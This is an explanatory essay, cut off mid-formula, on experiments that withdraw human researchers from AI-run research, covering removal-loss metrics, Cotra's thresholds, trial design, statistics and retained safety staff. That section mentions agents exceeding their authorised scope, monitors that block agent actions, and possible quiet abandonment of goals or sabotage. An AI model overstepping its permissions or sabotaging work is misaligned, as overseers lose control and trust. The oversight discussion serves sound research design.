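# Experiments that remove human researchers from AI-run research

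## What removing the humans is meant to measure

In a human-removal ablation, experimenters withdraw some or all of the human researchers from a research process that AI systems already largely carry out. The AI systems continue for a set period with the same computing power and goals, and the experimenters compare their progress with that of a matching process in which people work as usual. The difference in progress is an estimate of how much the research still depends on people.

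The answer would matter most for AI research at frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models and use them to help build the next ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where researchers, forecasters and policy experts discussed where this practice leads. The participants worried that people would understand and control less of a process they no longer carried out, and that faster progress would leave less time to notice problems and respond. They disagreed about the likely pace. Some expected each round of automation to speed up the next until AI advanced far faster than it does now, while others expected automation to level off at tasks that machines could not do. Toner and colleagues doubted that evidence could settle the dispute in advance, because each camp can explain away data that go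 against it. Measuring how far research gets without people would not settle it either, but it would bear more directly on the dispute than most of what companies publish.

### Who does what in AI research

AI research runs in a loop, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides into four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code and gathering the data), running them, and analysing the results, which then suggest new ideas. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. She has to decide whether the idea is worth some of the company's scarce computing power, write code that trains small models on each mix, watch the runs for crashes, and judge whether a two-point difference in score is real or noise. She then has to decide whether to pay for a test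 on a larger model, try a variant, or drop the idea.

Toner and colleagues sort the same work by job. Research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments running and build datasets. Research scientists form hypotheses, interpret unexpected results, choose among projects and allocate computing power. Somebody also has to raise money, hire staff and buy hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides the work more finely in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US government's database of occupations. It lists more than sixty research tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement). At 3, AI does large chunks under close human direction. At 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of the task while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

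By late 2026 AI agents had taken over most of the engineering. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write a program, run it, read the output and continue without a person typing each instruction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects the companies' own figures. Anthropic's model, Claude, writes more than 90% of the code the company merges into its codebase. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Using a six-step scale like Epoch AI's, it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research that month, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. People still set the higher-level directions and make the consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, although in one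 Anthropic project a person only set the direction and the agents designed every experiment.

These figures count work, and AI can do a large amount of work while still depending almost entirely on people. A task that Claude leads still has a human supervisor, who may catch the one error that would have ruined it. A little human time can also improve the results a lot while barely changing a count of workdays. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes attempts to have agents running on early-2026 models complete large software and research projects with almost no human help. On the AI research task, the agents spent most of their time on small adjustments, held back by weakness at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. On the software projects, they often made mistakes that a person with little knowledge of the project would find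 obvious, and the post's author expected fifteen minutes of human advice a day to help a lot.

Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude sessions consist of around 80% waiting for human input. Removing the people could therefore let the agents do up to five times as much work, but the value of that work would be doubtful if human input is what keeps it on course. The waiting time alone doesn't show whether the agents need the input.

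Chan and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks, the standard test sets for AI systems, mostly cover software engineering and leave out the choice of research ideas. They add that it is unclear how far a high score carries over to a real workplace. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for proposing experiments or setting research strategy. An experiment that removes the human researchers tests all of this work at once, including human contributions that nobody thought to put on a task list.

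A company may also delegate more or less than it could without loss. Pistillo and colleagues call the transfer of research functions to agents "Handoff", and regard it as complete only when agents have both the capability and the authority to do everything. A company under pressure from rivals might hand over authority even though its research would suffer badly without people. A cautious company might keep people in charge long after they had stopped speeding up its research.

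### What an ablation is

The word "ablation" comes from medicine, where it means removing or destroying tissue. Physiologists studied the brain by removing a region in an animal and observing which abilities disappeared. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the term for a routine check on their own designs. If a system answers 80% of questions correctly with a search tool and 65% without it, they attribute the difference of 15 percentage points to the tool.

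That credit holds only for this system. A stronger model might have the facts memorised and lose nothing without the tool, and a weaker one might be unable to use the tool at all. Similarly, an ablation that removes people from a laboratory measures what these researchers contribute alongside these agents on this research programme. The result is not a share of the credit, because the losses from removing different parts can add up to more than the whole. For example, a car loses all its speed without its engine, and also loses all its speed without its wheels.

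### Cotra's test and her three thresholds

Ajeya Cotra gives the most explicit statement of what the removal should show. She forecasts AI progress and now works at METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she says she published her predictions for 2026 on 14 January in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. One of them was about the (near) full automation of AI research and development. She counts the research as automated if the leading AI company's rate of technical progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25% if it fired all its members of technical staff. She gave this a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026.

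If progress is 25% slower, a year's advance takes sixteen months. Cotra calls the number pretty arbitrary, and Redwood Research instead uses a slowdown of about 5%, which would add less than three weeks to the year. The rest of the definition is less precise than the number. Cotra imagines that full automation would feel like human researchers setting broad goals, each worth several person-years of work, for teams of thousands of agents. But a company that has fired its technical staff would still need someone to set those goals, so the result would depend on who counts as technical staff and who stays.

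She returned to the definition in *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, which Planned Obsolescence published in the first half of 2026. There she replaces the single cut-off with three thresholds. (The six milestones are these three applied first to AI research and then to AI production, meaning the chips, factories and power plants behind it.)

Cotra starts with the example of farming, where tractors and combine harvesters greatly increase the harvest, but if every person stopped work tomorrow, the machines would stand still and there would be no harvest. According to Cotra, removing the people from any major sector of the economy, at any time in history, would likewise have cut output by 100%. **Adequacy** is the point at which removing the humans first cuts output by less than 100%, because the machines make some progress alone, however slow and wasteful. **Parity** is the point at which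 removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing all the humans, though people may still be better at many important subtasks. **Supremacy** is the point at which removing the humans raises output. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partnered with a computer has to defer to it on every move to draw against a strong program, and is therefore only a hindrance.

Cotra did not think that AI research had reached even adequacy. She expected that if teams of agents replaced all the human researchers and engineers, they would get "catastrophically stuck" and progress would stop within weeks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers a milder change and predicts that AI progress would likely slow dramatically if there were ten times fewer human researchers, or if they worked ten times slower. Neither judgement rests on a trial at a working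 laboratory, and Cotra's was tentative. Agents could already run for long periods, direct subagents and leave notes for one another, and she allowed that tens of thousands of them might advance the field a little over some years, even while writing a lot of bad code. She would not have been totally shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy. Agents have also taken on considerably more of the work since she wrote, so "within weeks" is best read as a view about the systems of early 2026.

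She adds that we won't easily tell when AI systems reach adequacy, because nobody would bother to hand research over to systems that could only just manage it. This seems right. An unstaffed laboratory that had barely passed the threshold would use as much computing power as a staffed one and produce a small fraction of the results, and no company would ordinarily choose that. So the threshold will probably go unnoticed unless someone pays for the experiment to find out.

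### Removal loss and its mirror

All of these tests become easier to compare once they share a measure. Call the process without its researchers the unstaffed arm, and the matching process in which people work as usual the staffed baseline. The removal loss is then

$$\text{removal loss} = 1 - \frac{\text{progress in the unstaffed arm}}{\text{progress in the staffed baseline}}$$

over the same period and on the same yardstick. (The period matters, since some losses take a long time to show.) Its mirror is the loss from removing the AI: one minus the ratio of what the people achieve without AI to what people and AI achieve together.

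A hypothetical laboratory makes 100 units of progress in a year with people and AI working together. The AI alone would make 40 units and the people alone 30. The removal loss is 60%, and the loss from removing the AI is 70%.

| Threshold | Condition | This laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Removal loss below 100% | Yes: 60% |
| Parity | Loss from removing the AI exceeds removal loss | Yes: 70% against 60% |
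| Cotra's full automation | Removal loss below 25% | No: 60% |
| Supremacy | Removal loss below zero | No: 60% |

The two losses add up to 130% because both include the output that people and AI can only produce together. The people alone make 30 units and the AI alone makes 40, so the other 30 units depend on both. Cotra makes the same point about farming, where giving up machinery would cut yields by well over 90% and removing the people would cut them by 100%, because people and machines are complements. The sum can also fall short of 100%. If the AI alone made 80 units and the people alone made 60, the losses would be 20% and 40%, because either side could do much of the work without the other.

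Parity alone is a poor guide to how a laboratory would fare without its people, because it compares only what the AI makes alone with what the people make alone, and ignores what they make together. Suppose they make 100 units together. If the AI alone makes 4 and the people alone make 3, the laboratory has reached parity, yet removing the people would cut output by 96%. If the AI alone makes 80 and the people alone make 90, the laboratory passes the 25% test without having reached parity. Cotra describes her full automation as somewhat better than parity. A laboratory could meet her standard before reaching parity only if AI sped up its human researchers by less than a third, which would be odd for a laboratory that can nearly run itself.

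Forecasters who use these words may therefore be predicting different things, though sometimes with similar probabilities. For the end of 2028, Redwood Research gives 30% for parity in AI research and perhaps 26% for its stricter 5% version of full automation. Because the two numbers are so close, Redwood seems to expect AI systems to go from parity to full automation quickly.

The Redwood Research post compares firing the humans with going back to the AI of 2020, rather than with losing AI entirely, because AI research cannot go on without any AI to study. It also counts as "humans" everyone at the leading company who can program or has done machine-learning research, which may be a larger group than Cotra's technical staff.

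### Why trials of AI assistance do not answer the question

Researchers already run a similar-looking kind of experiment, the randomised trial of AI assistance. They let people use AI on some randomly chosen tasks, forbid it on the others, and compare how fast the work gets done. METR has run such trials with software developers. 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* reports that AI slowed experienced developers down in METR's 2025 trial, while a more recent trial suggests the opposite but has methodological problems. Cotra wants many more of these trials, including ones that companies run on their own internal products.

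More trials comparing researchers with and without AI would be welcome, but they estimate the loss from removing the AI, not the loss from removing the humans. In the laboratory above, such a trial would compare 100 units with 30 and show that AI makes the researchers 3.3 times as productive, which is equivalent to a 70% loss from removing the AI. It would not measure the 40 units that the AI would make alone. If the AI would make zero units alone, or 95, the trial would give the same result, although the loss from removing the humans would be 100% or 5%, respectively.

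A slowdown is no more informative. If developers work more slowly with an AI tool than without it, the tool may be poor, or it may be good but they spend the time prompting it and checking its output. In the second case, the tool might finish the same task faster without them.

Studying the assisted work closely and subtracting what the people seem to contribute doesn't solve the problem either. Toner and colleagues note that researchers at frontier companies know their own models well enough to choose tasks that suit the models' strengths and avoid their weaknesses. An assisted project's success therefore depends partly on a human decision about what to delegate, which is easy to overlook because it comes before the recorded work begins. When an experiment removes the humans, the agents have to make that decision themselves.

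The two kinds of experiment complement each other. Comparing a baseline that has human researchers with an arm that has none is enough to test for adequacy, supremacy and Cotra's 25% cut-off. Testing for parity also requires a third group of people working without modern AI, which a trial of assistance provides.

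## Setting up the staffed and unstaffed arms

Chan and colleagues made the published proposal closest to a human-removal ablation, as one of fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. They would give the same AI research tasks to mixed teams of people and AI, human-only teams and AI-only teams. The mixed teams would follow a protocol fixed beforehand, which might let the people review the agents' output, redirect them, supply context or take over a subtask. Comparing the mixed teams with the AI-only teams gives the removal loss on those tasks, and comparing them with the human-only teams gives the loss from removing the AI. One experiment could therefore test for all three of Cotra's thresholds.

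Chan and colleagues rate these experiments as moderately feasible. People with the right machine-learning skills are expensive to recruit, and the experimenters have to standardise how people and agents work together. But if someone has already measured how human experts perform on a set of tasks, adding AI-only teams costs very little.

Most of the limits they list concern how to interpret the gap between the mixed teams and the agents working alone. The gap depends on people's skill, so a trial with graduate students might show that people add little even if senior researchers would add a lot. It also depends on the tasks, since long, ambiguous problems favour collaboration while well-defined, parallel work favours agents alone. What the gap shows about oversight depends on the protocol. If the people mostly oversee the agents, a better result for the mixed teams shows that oversight still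 improves the work, but if people and agents work side by side without interacting, the result is uninformative about oversight.

Chan and colleagues also warn that evaluation tasks lack much of what makes real research hard, such as unclear objectives, long horizons and coordination across projects. Somebody has already decided that each task is worth doing and how to score it. An ablation on live research could also remove humans from those decisions, but live research is much harder to divide into two comparable arms.

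### What to assign to each arm

The experimenters first need to choose the unit of assignment, which is what they place in one arm or the other. If they assigned single coding tasks, they would collect data quickly, since a laboratory might complete thousands in a month. But a person would still choose each task, describe it and decide what to do with the result, so the trial wouldn't measure the effect of removing that person. If the unit is a project lasting weeks or months, the agents in the unstaffed arm must choose the experiments, interpret them and decide when to give up. If it is a team, they also choose among projects, and if it is a whole laboratory, they also divide the computing power among teams.

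Cotra's 25% test is about a whole laboratory, but a company usually has only one, so experimenters would have nothing to randomise. Projects look like the best compromise for a first trial, because there are enough of them to compare and each involves a fair amount of research judgement. The removal loss would probably be smaller for projects than for the laboratory, since people elsewhere in the company would still decide which projects to start.

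Once they have a list of projects, the experimenters should assign them to the two arms at random. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review that draws on controlled experiments in several fields, gives the standard reason: random assignment lets experimenters attribute a difference in results to the intervention rather than to existing differences. Here the intervention is removing the human researchers. If research leads chose the projects for the unstaffed arm, they would naturally pick ones that agents could handle, and the measured removal loss would be too small.

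Random assignment balances the arms on average, but with a few dozen projects one arm could easily get most of the hard ones. To reduce this risk, the experimenters can pair projects of similar subject, length, budget and expected difficulty, then toss a coin to decide which project in each pair goes to the staffed arm. The closest match is to run the same project in both arms from identical copies of the code. This duplicates work, and any result that leaks from one arm reveals the answer to the other, so it suits short projects better than long ones.

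A removal ablation could conceal the assignment to staffed and unstaffed arms until the research leads have locked in each project's goals, budget and forecast. Otherwise, a lead who knew that agents would be working alone might write a more careful brief. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a similar precaution in a planned pilot, in which 50 students will review research manuscripts and then receive either a human review or AI feedback. The experimenters will randomise within levels of study (undergraduate, master's and doctoral) and conceal the assignment until each student has locked in a first review.

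Both arms should get the same brief, which should state the objective, the deadline, the budget and how graders will score the result. If the brief also lists the experiments to run, the unstaffed arm still benefits from a good deal of human judgement, and the trial measures the loss from removing people after they have finished planning. This can be reasonable, provided the experimenters say that they did not remove humans from planning.

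### Equal computing power, and the salaries

Both arms should start with the same model versions, tools and code. If a better model becomes available during the experiment, either both arms should switch to it on the same day or neither should.

Giving both arms equal computing power is less simple, because they may not use the same allowance equally. Agents that no longer spend around 80% of each session waiting for people could use up a three-month allowance in under three weeks. A weekly cap would prevent this but would also remove one of the advantages of working without people. A single cap for the whole period seems better, since each arm can then decide when to use its allowance. The cap should cover computing power for both running the agents and doing their experiments, because an arm could otherwise substitute one for the other.

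Removing the people also saves their salaries. Suppose a team costs $1 million a month in pay and $4 million in computing power. With the same computing power but no people, the agents make 70% as much progress as the full team, a removal loss of 30%. If the salary money is spent on computing too, the agents' computing power rises by 25%. Assume that progress grows with computing power raised to the power 0.4 (an invented but not unreasonable figure). The agents then make about 9% more progress, and the removal loss falls to about 23%. With the same agents, the team therefore fails Cotra's 25% test if the two arms have equal computing power but passes it if they have equal budgets.

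Giving both arms equal computing power measures what the people contribute to this research process, while giving them equal budgets measures whether the company gets more from people or from more computing power. The second is closer to the decision a company faces. Cotra's 25% test could use either setup, because she doesn't specify what happens to the pay of the staff who leave. But in her essay for Planned Obsolescence, the chess comparison is about winning as many games as possible per dollar, and she describes supremacy as the point where people are no longer worth the overhead or the cost of their food, so an equal budget fits supremacy better.

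For the main comparison, it is better to give both arms equal computing power, so that they differ only in whether they have human researchers. The experimenters could add a third arm that spends the saved salaries on extra computing power. A company whose chips are all in use might struggle to get more within a few weeks, so this arm would often have to take computing power from other projects.

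### Leaks between the arms

A leak is any route by which human work done during the trial reaches the unstaffed arm. (Work that people did before the trial is carryover, which depends mainly on how long the trial runs.)

Shared code is probably the most common way for one arm to affect the other. Suppose both arms use the same program for loading training data. A researcher in the staffed baseline finds and fixes a bug that has been corrupting one batch in fifty. The unstaffed agents pick up the fix the next morning and get results that they would not have got alone, which makes the removal loss look too small. The loss also looks too small if agents in the unstaffed arm break a shared program and slow down the staffed baseline.

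Documents can also give agents in the unstaffed arm some of the human judgement that the experimenters meant to remove. Agents can often search a company's internal notes and messages, where people outside the trial keep posting plans, results and opinions about what is worth trying. An agent might, for example, find a researcher's two-page research plan.

Agents in the unstaffed arm may also ask people for help. An agent trained to work with people will tend to do this when it gets stuck, and most people answer. It might also ask an agent on another team that has a human supervisor. If the Redwood Research post is right, even fifteen minutes of advice a day could distort the result.

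To avoid sharing code and documents between the arms, the experimenters can give each arm its own copy, frozen at the start. The staffed arm also needs to be isolated from the rest of the company, or it will benefit from colleagues' improvements that the unstaffed arm doesn't get. For trials of AI assistance, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving the people without AI a placeholder interface with the same layout and the AI features disabled. The equivalent for the unstaffed arm would be a help channel that answers every question with the same automatic message, which tells the agent that nobody is available and that it should use its own judgement.

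If the withdrawn researchers join the staffed baseline, it will have more people than usual and the experiment will overestimate the loss from removing researchers. Paid leave or unrelated work would avoid this, though researchers are unlikely to stop talking to each other about a project they care about.

Some leaks will happen anyway, so the experimenters need a rule for what counts as compliance. The same guidelines give the example of counting participants as compliant if they use the assigned AI tool for more than 80% of tasks. In a removal ablation, the experimenters might set a limit of ten minutes of logged human contact per project per month and report how many projects stayed within it. The main analysis should still keep every project in its assigned arm. Agents will ask for help most on the hardest projects, so dropping projects with leaks would leave the unstaffed arm with the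 easier ones.

### Blind grading

Whoever judges a project's progress may mark it generously or harshly if they know which arm it came from. Under the guidelines, experimenters should report separately whether participants, administrators, graders and analysts knew the assignment, and state where concealment was impossible. In a removal ablation, the researchers know whether they have been removed, and the agents will probably work it out too after getting several identical replies from the help channel.

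Graders and analysts can still work blind. The guidelines recommend removing metadata from the outputs, shuffling their order, and using graders who have no other part in the study. Graders should apply the same scoring rules to both arms. Style is harder to hide, because a report written by an agent alone may read differently from one that a researcher has edited. In the student pilot, every reviewer fills in the same structured form, and the experimenters remove signs of the group before the coders see it. Experimenters running a removal ablation could do the same, and could also ask graders to guess which arm each project came from. If the graders guess right much more than half the time, the grading was not really blind. Analysts can work with the arms labelled A and B until they have finished the analysis code.

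Company researchers make poor graders because they will recognise their colleagues' projects and may have a stake in the result. Outsiders would need unusual access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to embed independent evaluators, with access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could keep the record of random assignments and do the grading.

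The evaluators might not be free to publish what they saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other AI developers. The main result of a removal ablation is easier to publish because it is a ratio, which reveals little about the research behind it. Before the trial starts, the company and the evaluators could agree to publish the removal loss, its margin of error, the number of projects and the number of human interventions, whatever the result.

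### What METR learned about recruitment

Even a well-designed trial gives misleading results if it includes the wrong projects. METR had this problem in its developer trials, which removed the AI rather than the humans. In the first, which used data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). That result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns the tools of early 2025.

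METR (2026) reports problems with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks from their own projects. The developers described each task before METR decided at random whether they could use AI on it. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence about the size of any speed-up.

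The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. The missing developers and tasks were probably the ones that AI helped most, so METR thinks its estimate is likely too low.

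The size of this underestimate is hard to establish. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data using values chosen to favour large speed-ups and finds a speed-up of 20%, compared with about 6% overall in METR's data. Its author offers the 20% as a way to explore what selection might hide, not as a best guess.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials that give developers fixed tasks instead of letting them choose. It could also assign each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who refuse to work without AI would be even less likely to join. The trial would also need more people to detect the same effect. METR also plans to use observational data, questionnaires and tests of agents working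 alone, none of which require people to give up AI.

Experimenters running a removal ablation don't have to persuade agents to work without people, but they still have to persuade research leads to supply projects. A lead who expects agents to ruin her most important project will try to keep it out of the trial. The trial would then lack the projects where people matter most, and it would underestimate the removal loss. To limit this, they could draw projects at random from the laboratory's full list, require a written reason for every refusal, and publish the number of refusals.

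In METR's trial, some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. Unstaffed projects may likewise stall, and the experimenters should count a stalled project as a poor result instead of leaving it out. Some developers also chose different kinds of task when they had agents, to suit the strengths of AI. Agents working alone may similarly come to favour work they do well, which is another reason to grade both arms against the original brief.

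### Why finding no difference is not enough

If projects vary as much as the calculation below assumes, a trial with 20 projects in each arm would miss a true 25% slowdown about four times in five. Suppose the typical unstaffed project in such a trial made 25% less progress than the typical staffed one. The 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 55% to a gain of about 25%, so the difference would not be statistically significant. A company might announce that removing its researchers had no significant effect, even though the data would fit a large loss about as well as a gain.

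Cotra's test therefore needs a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The experimenters choose a margin in advance, here a 25% loss. They assume that the true loss is at least that large, and reject that assumption only if the whole confidence interval lies below 25%. In the trial above, the interval reaches 55%, so the laboratory doesn't pass. In a much larger trial, the interval might run from 4% to 16%, and the laboratory would pass even though the slowdown was statistically significant.

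Small trials rarely establish non-inferiority or equivalence. The student pilot had 25 people in each group and, according to its own report, cannot establish either.

### How many projects a trial needs

The number of projects needed depends mostly on how much progress varies between projects. Because the removal loss is based on a ratio, we use the natural logarithm of progress. A 25% slowdown is then a difference of ln 0.75, or about −0.288. We assume a standard deviation of 0.8 on this scale, so a project one standard deviation above the typical one makes 2.2 times as much progress. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI research, and the true figure could well be higher.

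To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% slowdown with a two-sided 5% test, the number of projects per arm must be

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(\ln 0.75)^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.8^2 \times 7.85}{0.0828} \approx 122$$

where σ is the standard deviation, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% test and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Two arms of 122 make 244 projects. METR's first developer trial had 246 tasks, according to a participant's account on domenic.me, but those were single pieces of work on a codebase, and a research project can take months.

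Matching projects in pairs reduces the number needed. If the logarithms of progress in the two halves of a pair have a correlation of 0.7, the experimenters multiply the formula's result by 1 − 0.7 and need 37 pairs, or 74 projects. A correlation that high would be plausible for the same project run twice. For different projects that look similar, 0.3 might be more realistic, which would require 85 pairs.

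These figures are for detecting a slowdown of 25%. Showing that the loss is below 25% can take many more projects, depending on how large the loss really is:

| True removal loss | Projects per arm, unmatched | Matched pairs, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 122 | 37 |
| 10% | 303 | 91 |
| 20% | 2,413 | 724 |

All three rows give an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test with a 25% margin. A laboratory with a true loss of 20% meets Cotra's definition, but no feasible trial of this kind could show it. In practice, a trial can confirm full automation only when the removal loss is well below the cut-off.

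The number of projects needed depends just as much on the assumed standard deviation. A standard deviation of 0.4 lowers it from 122 per arm to 31, and one of 1.2 raises it to 274. The formula also treats projects as independent, which they aren't if they share a team, a codebase or a set of agents' notes. If the experimenters assigned whole teams with ten projects each, and one tenth of the variation in progress were between teams, each arm would need about 232 projects instead of 122, spread over 24 teams.

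The logarithm of progress is also undefined for a project that makes none, and the unstaffed arm may contain many such projects if Cotra is right that agents working alone get stuck. The experimenters could instead compare average progress in the two arms. That would also be closer to what a company cares about, since a few very successful projects may account for most of its progress, but estimating such an average well usually takes more data. The experimenters need to choose between the two measures before they see any results.

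### Who stays

The unstaffed arm still needs some people, the retained staff, to keep the trial safe and lawful. Agents at more than one AI company went beyond their authorised scope in 2026, so it would be irresponsible to run this arm without anyone able to stop it. The retained staff may stop work but not direct it. They would include engineers who can shut down a run or cut off network access, reviewers who read reports of suspicious behaviour, and someone accountable for the legal use of data.

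Whether this leaves the arm meaningfully unstaffed depends on how often they have to act, and Anthropic's monitoring gives some idea. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents in August 2026, and that an automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions Anthropic analysed, or roughly 21,000 in the month. A second automated system checks the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. Only about 50 cases a week reach a person. According to Mint, Anthropic designed the monitoring to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

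Fifty cases a week among 30,000 agents is one a week for every 600 agents. At that rate, an unstaffed arm with 300 agents would send the retained staff about one case a fortnight, or six or seven in three months, which would hardly amount to human direction of the research. But the rate comes from a company where researchers also supervise the agents and may correct problems that the monitors would otherwise escalate. It also counts only the highest-priority cases. Without researchers, and with a more cautious rule about what people should see, the number could be several times higher.

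Experimenters should log every intervention, including the time, the reason, the minutes spent and the exact words the agents received. The words matter because even a refusal can give the agents advice. If a reviewer stops a run and explains that the dataset contains private information and a cleaner version exists, she has solved the agents' problem for them. A fixed message that the action is not permitted reveals much less. The automated monitors should apply the same rules to both arms, since blocks that applied only to the unstaffed arm would slow it down for reasons unrelated to the missing researchers.

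The hardest cases will be those where the work is safe but going badly. Suppose a reviewer checking for security problems notices that the agents have quietly abandoned a difficult objective and are refining an old method instead. She would normally tell someone, but during the trial she has to let them continue, perhaps for weeks, unless she suspects deliberate sabotage. The experimenters should agree on this rule with the retained staff beforehand, because staff who see expensive computing power being wasted will be strongly tempted to step in.

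To see whether the interventions affected the result, the experimenters can calculate the removal loss twice, once using each project's final result and once counting only the progress made before the first intervention. If the loss is below 25% both times, the laboratory's pass didn't depend on help from the retained staff.

### One team or the whole laboratory

The main cost of the trial is the progress the company gives up. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a month on research and would lose 60% of its progress without people. If progress is worth what the company pays for it, withdrawing everyone costs $600 million a month. Withdrawing a team that accounts for 1% of the spending costs $6 million a month. The company would also keep paying the withdrawn researchers, but their pay is already included in the research spending.

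Withdrawing researchers from the whole laboratory could do damage well beyond that sum. A company that fell months behind its rivals might not catch up, and some researchers might take jobs elsewhere. The company would also get only a single observation, with no staffed baseline. It could compare the result only with its own earlier progress or with other companies, which would have different models and goals.

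A trial large enough to test the 25% cut-off lies somewhere between the two. Suppose the 1% team runs five projects at once, at $2 million a month each. The 37 matched pairs would then take up about fifteen such teams. Over three months, the 37 unstaffed projects would use $222 million of the research budget. With a removal loss of 60% the company would give up about $133 million of progress, and with a loss of 10% only about $22 million. The trial therefore becomes much cheaper as a laboratory approaches full automation, which is also when its result would matter most. (If the company ran each project twice to get well-matched pairs, it would have to pay for the duplicates as well.)

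A single team could not test the 25% cut-off. With five matched pairs and the same assumptions as before, a trial could reliably detect only a loss of about 65% or more. That is still enough to check some of the stronger claims, such as Cotra's expectation that agents without people would get stuck within weeks, which would show up as a loss close to 100%. A company could test this by withdrawing one team, and could withdraw more teams if the agents kept making progress.

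## Which human roles to remove

A trial that removes a whole team can show how much the research depends on those people, but not which parts of their work it needs. Suppose the agents make half as much progress alone. They may be choosing poor ideas, in which case the company could keep a few senior researchers to choose projects. If they are instead choosing good ideas but trusting results that a bug produced, it would do better to keep reviewers. To find out, the experimenters have to remove the roles separately.

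### Eight roles

AI research has at least eight human roles that experimenters could try to remove:

| Role | What people do | What agents must do without them |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Decide which problems matter and what would count as success | Turn a broad aim into specific objectives |
| Proposing ideas | Suggest methods and rank them | Generate and rank their own |
| Designing experiments | Choose the data, comparisons and sample size | Write the whole plan |
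| Coding | Write and debug programs | Build and repair everything |
| Watching runs | Notice crashes and odd behaviour | Decide when to stop or restart |
| Interpreting results | Judge what a result means and whether to continue | Decide to continue, revise or give up |
| Reviewing | Check code and claims before others rely on them | Approve one another's work |
| Allocating compute | Divide computing power among projects | Divide a fixed budget themselves |

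The hours people spend on a role are a poor guide to how much it matters. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews with eight researchers, whose accounts suggested that hypotheses and planning were vital but took little of a project's time, while coding and debugging took much more. Removing people from coding would probably do little harm now that agents do most of it, but removing them from a few hours of planning might do a lot.

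According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people are still better than AI at picking important problems, telling reliable results from unreliable ones, and recognising when to abandon an approach. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research systems, similarly describes checking results, interpreting them and rejecting weak directions as much harder to automate than literature search, drafting and coding. Neither source bases its claims on removing people from these roles, so they suggest which roles to test but not how much worse the research would be without people in them.

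Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, compared agents' decisions with people's at three stages of research, using 152 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave agents the human-written inputs to each stage. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' work scored 0.29 for similarity to the original on ideas (counting only the best idea per paper), 0.36 on experiment plans and 0.65 on writing. A low score doesn't necessarily mean bad research, since a different idea may be just as good. The main runs used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that the researchers chose because its training data predated the papers. Because every stage started from human work, the scores don't measure what happens when a poor idea leads to a poor experiment.

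Removing a role is harder than removing a person, because one person usually fills several roles. The same researcher might propose ideas, fix bugs and review colleagues' results. To remove only her ideas, the experimenters have to restrict what she may say. For example, they could let her approve or reject an experiment but not explain what she would have done instead, because then she would be designing the next experiment.

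People can also fill a role in advance by writing instructions. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using agents in mathematics and machine learning, describes a setup where the researcher supplies an idea, a plan and a list of approaches already tried. The agent runs experiments unattended for hours or days, following written rules such as changing one variable per experiment and doing a quick check before a full benchmark. The researcher has set the goal, proposed the idea and settled much of the experimental method before the run begins. A trial of this setup would remove people only from coding, watching runs and interpreting results.

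### Removing one role and restoring one role

Once they have defined the roles, experimenters can remove all of them, remove one from a fully staffed process, or restore one to a process without people. Write N for the full set of roles and v(S) for the progress made when people fill only the roles in S. For a role i,

$$\text{loss from removing it} = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}), \qquad \text{gain from restoring it} = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

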